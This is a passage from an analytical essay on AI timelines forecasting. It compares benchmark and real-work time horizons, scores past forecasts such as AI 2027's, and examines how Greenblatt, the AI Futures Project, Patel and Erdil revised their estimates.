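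Some critics suggest that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. To account for a factor of 33, its lead would have to be about 18 months at METR's latest pace of progress. But on the Epoch index, its best public model in September was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra, though Anthropic's unreleased models may be stronger. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but The Rundown AI points out that leading a task under human supervision is not the same as completing it unaided. The critics' objection can't be tested until Anthropic releases data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam has asked it to do so and calls its redactions of METR's evidence irresponsible.

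Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for forecasts than the gap's present size. According to the essay, OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. The rough estimates from OpenAI's figures also suggest a widening gap. From March to October, a benchmark time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold, while the time horizon on real work grew 2.6-fold at 50% success and 1.3-fold at 80%. The gap therefore widened by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 3 at 80%, unless the changing mix of tasks explains the difference.

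### How a gap becomes a delay

If benchmark and real time horizons double at the same pace, a gap of a factor *F* delays every milestone by

d × log₂ F,

where *d* is the doubling time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay is 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months and 20 months at one of four months. An error in the size of the gap does limited harm. If the true factor is 66, the delay increases by only one more doubling time.

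If real work has a longer doubling time, *d′*, the delay before it reaches a level *X* is

d′ × log₂ F + (d′ − d) × log₂(X/h₀),

where *h₀* is the benchmark time horizon today. The second term grows with *X*, so more ambitious milestones suffer longer delays. The table starts from 80% time horizons of 6.6 hours on benchmarks and 12 minutes in real work. Its last two columns use the doubling times estimated from OpenAI's data at 50% and 80% success.

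| 80% time horizon reaches | Benchmarks, doubling every 3.6 months | Real work, same pace | Real work, every 5 months | Real work, every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | 9 months | 28 months | 38 months | 12 years |
| One working month | 17 months | 35 months | 49 months | 15 years |
| One working year | 30 months | 48 months | 66 months | 21 years |

With a doubling time of five months, the delay grows from 29 months for a working week to 37 months for a working year. With a doubling time of 19 months, the benchmark trend would be almost useless for predicting real work. The five-month figure deserves more weight because it requires much less extrapolation, but both figures are based on seven months of data from one company.

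Forecasters should also check whether they have already allowed for the gap. Someone who requires a ten-year benchmark time horizon for a superhuman coder, partly because real projects are messier than tests, has already built a large gap into the forecast, so adding another 18 months would count it twice. The correction belongs in forecasts that take a one-month benchmark time horizon to mean that AI can do a month of an employee's work.

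A company could find out whether the gap is widening by giving each new model the same sample of its real tasks and having the same people grade the results. If OpenAI reran its March tasks with its October agents, a change in the mix of tasks could not affect the comparison. A success rate well below 46% on the old two-to-four-hour tasks would mean that much of the apparent progress came from choosing tasks better suited to the agents.

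## How well have forecasters done, and how have they revised?

A group of 421 readers of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, forecast around the start of 2025 how AI would develop that year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and found that the median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close to the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
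|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (main set, easier than Tier 4) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The last column compares gains in log odds, except for RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1, the level of human experts. The geometric mean of the five ratios is 1.07, so progress was only about 7% faster than the median forecasts implied.

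Forecasters who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often ignored the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at cyberattacks would bring more scrutiny. Some forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the highest average score the tasks allow, so those forecasters had probably not checked the limit. The RE-Bench outcome is uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher.

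The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Their forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from the true starting figure would have given $22 billion and removed about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other half came from underestimating growth, as many forecasters assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold.

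They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. It raised three, for cybersecurity (the median forecast was 60%), model autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological and nuclear risks (30%). A forecaster who had said 50% each time would have scored slightly better, though three questions are too few to show much. But the median forecaster overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

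### Errors mostly in one direction

Larger errors have mostly been underestimates. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. Forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model scored about 50%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, had also underestimated the scores, and he moved his median date for human-level AI from about 2060 to 2050.

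The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several of the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, and an older survey of researchers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
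|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most of the panel) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
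| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than those of most panel members. For the last row, over 1,000 researchers were asked about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

The table makes the errors look more one-sided than they are. Todd did the scoring in October 2026, when a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not too high. For example, Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may well turn out too high, but it does not yet count as a miss. The rows are also not independent, since better training in checkable reasoning raises scores in both mathematics and programming. But neither problem can explain the gap between a forecast of 32% and an outcome of 94%.

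Todd blames two mistakes. The first was often forecasting halfway between the old trend and the faster growth since 2024, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth would last. The second was thinking of progress in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large in log odds as one from 10% to 20%.

Leaders of AI companies were the main exception. They were usually slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

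### How much the choice of forecasters matters

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. But superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored 169 people on 38 questions they had answered in 2022. Those questions also covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, so the groups could still have differed on AI.

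In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the survey provides little evidence about forecasters who doubt that AI will reach human level.

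A good record didn't prevent later errors either. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters, but revised the 24-hour forecast for 2026 within two months of making it. The groups' errors were mostly similar, because most forecasters had to guess from the same short trend and guessed too low.

### *AI 2027* against the calendar

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view. It presents a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, with dated predictions along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the predictions for the first year with what happened. The table also includes a revenue figure for 2026 from Todd.

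| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A $500 billion AI company in June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon on the model's central path | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Growth in the largest training run during 2025 | Probably none beyond GPT-4.5 |
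| $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest company in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The February figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Without that weighting, the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also judged AI's speed-up of research to be behind schedule, mainly because they now thought they had overestimated it at the scenario's start.

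A pace of 75% is less of a failure than it sounds, because 2027 was the authors' most likely year, not their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2028 as the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and suggests reading the scenario as the 80th percentile for speed. Mid-2027 is 27 months from April 2025 and mid-2028 is 39, so a forecaster whose median was a year later than the scenario expected a pace of about 27/39, or 69% of the scenario's.

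Many of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were also right, such as agents that could book a trip but failed to attract many users. Its political predictions were less accurate. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and there is no sign of that.

### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has repeatedly estimated the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the start of 2029. Because the event and date stayed the same, Bayes' rule gives the likelihood ratio that each revision implies.

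| Date of forecast | Probability | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | |
| August 2025 | 15% | 0.53 |
| March 2026 | About 26% | 2.0 |

Greenblatt's August revision was based on new data. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but there had been no large jump in capability. GPT-5's time horizon was far short of the 8 hours that very fast progress might have produced. If about half of Greenblatt's probability for early automation had depended on such a jump, removing that half would make the ratio of the new probability to the old one close to the 0.53 in the table.

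Greenblatt used judgment to estimate what had to happen next. He gave only a 25% chance that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He thought automating research engineering would probably take well over a year more, and the rest of AI research perhaps another three to 18 months. His probability of full automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because growth slightly above the old trend also made a long plateau less likely.

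Greenblatt then expected the time horizon to double every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5, that rate would have given about 12 hours by September 2026, or 19 hours using METR's later estimate for GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. The August revision fitted the evidence at the time, but progress over the next year was faster than it predicted.

In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt reversed it in a post for Redwood Research. Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 had exceeded expectations. AI agents had also completed easily checked software projects far larger than Greenblatt had thought possible by then. Greenblatt also relied on two predictions that nobody could yet check, that training compute would increase greatly during 2026 and that better software around the models would bring more gains.

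Greenblatt weighed these against the observations that AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its general skill and that most AI research either needs judgment or takes a lot of resources to check. Doubling the odds is a moderate response to several surprises that partly share a cause. Greenblatt's two revisions returned the forecast to its starting point. Greenblatt also called the figures unstable, and had moved moderately towards *later* dates in the previous week just by thinking more, so the difference between 25% and 26% is not meaningful.

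### The AI Futures Project moves later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have swung further. The table shows the project's dates for one milestone, an AI that can match the best people in nearly every kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down; Greenblatt's analysis |
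| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster time horizon growth; a lower requirement |

Most of the delay in forecast dates in 2025 came from changes in modelling. Lifland's July revision followed corrections that titotal and others had prompted. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. A significant part of that change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less in the period before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's August revision followed a conversation with Greenblatt, so the two revisions are not independent signs of slower progress.

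In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast date for the automation of coding earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed to automate coding from three working years to one.

A rough calculation shows how much each change mattered. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 1.2 hours, and reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, would take 12.3 doublings. At a constant pace, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months, and the lower requirement by another 6. If the requirement is lowered first, the shorter doubling time accounts for 16 months and the lower requirement for 9. The faster trend therefore explains two-thirds to three-quarters of the revision. Kokotajlo's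 own model lets growth speed up, so its dates are earlier, but the split should be similar.

Part of the faster trend came from METR changing its tasks and re-examining existing results, rather than from new information about AI. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement based on his judgment that Opus 4.6 was very impressive. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast twice, through its measured time horizon and through his impression of it. Counting both is reasonable only if his impression came from something METR's tasks had missed, such as the model's usefulness in real projects.

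### A result the model had given less than 4%

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast again, now predicting a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. The largest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, they inferred that AI alone had raised it to 1.7 times its historical level. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

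A sound model will sometimes produce a surprise like this, about once in 25 independent predictions. The miss still counts against the model if some alternative made the result more likely. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model, and the alternatives gave the result a 25% chance. Confidence in the model should then fall to

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 39%.

Because the forecast was only months old, the surprise was mostly about how much AI was already helping inside Anthropic, which outsiders had misjudged. The December 2025 rebuild had lowered the model's estimate of that help. titotal had good evidence that the original model overstated AI's help for 2025, but if METR is right, the rebuilt model understated it for 2026.

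Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded the simulated futures that did not match the new estimate. This is a legitimate use of Bayes' rule, but it relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model. If the model is wrong about how AI assistance speeds up progress, discarding simulations will not correct the error. They looked for the reason the forecast had missed but reached no firm conclusion, and they also used several simpler methods.

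| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight line through AI's ability to choose good research | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of research per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential through staff's reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

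The model's date moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the matching futures. The methods draw on much of the same recent evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

Whether the evidence justifies so large a revision depends on how likely a twofold pace would be today if the milestone were far away. If a forecaster raised the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 from 25% in August to 60% in November, the implied likelihood ratio is 4.5. METR estimated a twofold pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Assuming the pace should now be about 2 if the milestone is near and 1.2 if it is far away, this estimate gives a ratio of 3.4 if the range is an 80% interval and 18 if it is a 95% interval, so the revision looks reasonable. But if half of the futures in which the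 milestone comes late also have a twofold pace today, the ratio drops below 2, and the forecast should rise to no more than 40%.

### Reasons to move less

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that fast progress today is quite consistent with superintelligence arriving late. Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later reconsidered what caused them. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model Tadepalli cites, doubling the usual growth rate of this computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

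Tadepalli also tested the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. By the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI's staff gave much lower answers about what they would trade, implying a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But they were comparing current AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers exclude any help GPT-5.2 already gave.

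Tadepalli's third piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks, although DeepMind's figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research now determined which company leads, DeepMind should have fallen further behind.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepted the new evidence and revised strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which progress then keeps accelerating until AI is far more capable than people. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power had already cancelled the benefit of extra research labour, but such a shortage could still do so later.

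Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, estimated the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complained that many people were only then making revisions they should have made months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported much of the acceleration. By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who expected METR to confirm those reports should have made most of their revision beforehand. People who distrusted the companies had a better reason to wait for METR's results.

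### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models' inability to learn on the job made them much less useful than their test scores would lead people to expect. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

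METR's report and the companies' own figures contributed, but Patel gives great weight to mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same persistence and ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Toby Ord had objected that AI shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies care less about these than mathematicians do, because a company benefits from any method that improves its models, even if nobody understands why it works.

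The analogy is weakest for work that takes a lot of resources to check. A computer can verify a proof with little computation, but testing a new way to train large models can take a great deal. Greenblatt thought in the spring that little of AI research could be checked both easily and with few resources.

Patel (2026) maintains the earlier criticism in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calling it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. Patel mainly revised the assumed route. If AI can automate AI research without being able to learn on the job, its successors may acquire that ability sooner. This revision responds to new results, but it also changes P(M | c), the probability of the milestone given a level of capability.

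### How people can agree on scores and disagree by decades

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, revised his forecast less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

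Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI systems will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether better AI can keep accelerating AI research with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks this feedback would probably produce a lot more progress. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify that much confidence.

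Epoch AI had already used Lifland and Erdil to illustrate how people can disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what those scores mean. Two hypothetical forecasters might both start from an 80% time horizon of 7 hours in late 2026 and expect it to double every four months for the next two years. Their benchmark forecasts for those two years would be identical, but the dates they forecast could still be far apart if they disagreed about what the scores mean.

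The first believes that AI can automate research once the time horizon reaches one working month, which takes 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half. The second requires ten working years and multiplies that by 33 to account for the transfer gap. That takes 16.5 doublings in total, which would be five and a half years at the same pace. While growth remains exponential, even a huge disagreement about the required level moves the date by only a few years.

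To disagree by decades, the two forecasters must also expect different growth after the period they agree on. Suppose the second forecaster thinks spending on chips will slow in late 2028, AI will not make up for the slowdown, and the doubling time will rise to 18 months. The remaining 10.5 doublings then take almost 16 years, and the milestone arrives in about 2044 instead of 2028.

Medians can also make two forecasters seem further apart than they are. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's median dates differ by more than a decade, but Erdil gives a 20% chance of arrival before 2029 and Kokotajlo somewhat over 50%, which they agreed was not a huge difference. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of very early arrival can still have a late median if much of the remaining probability lies in the 2040s and beyond.
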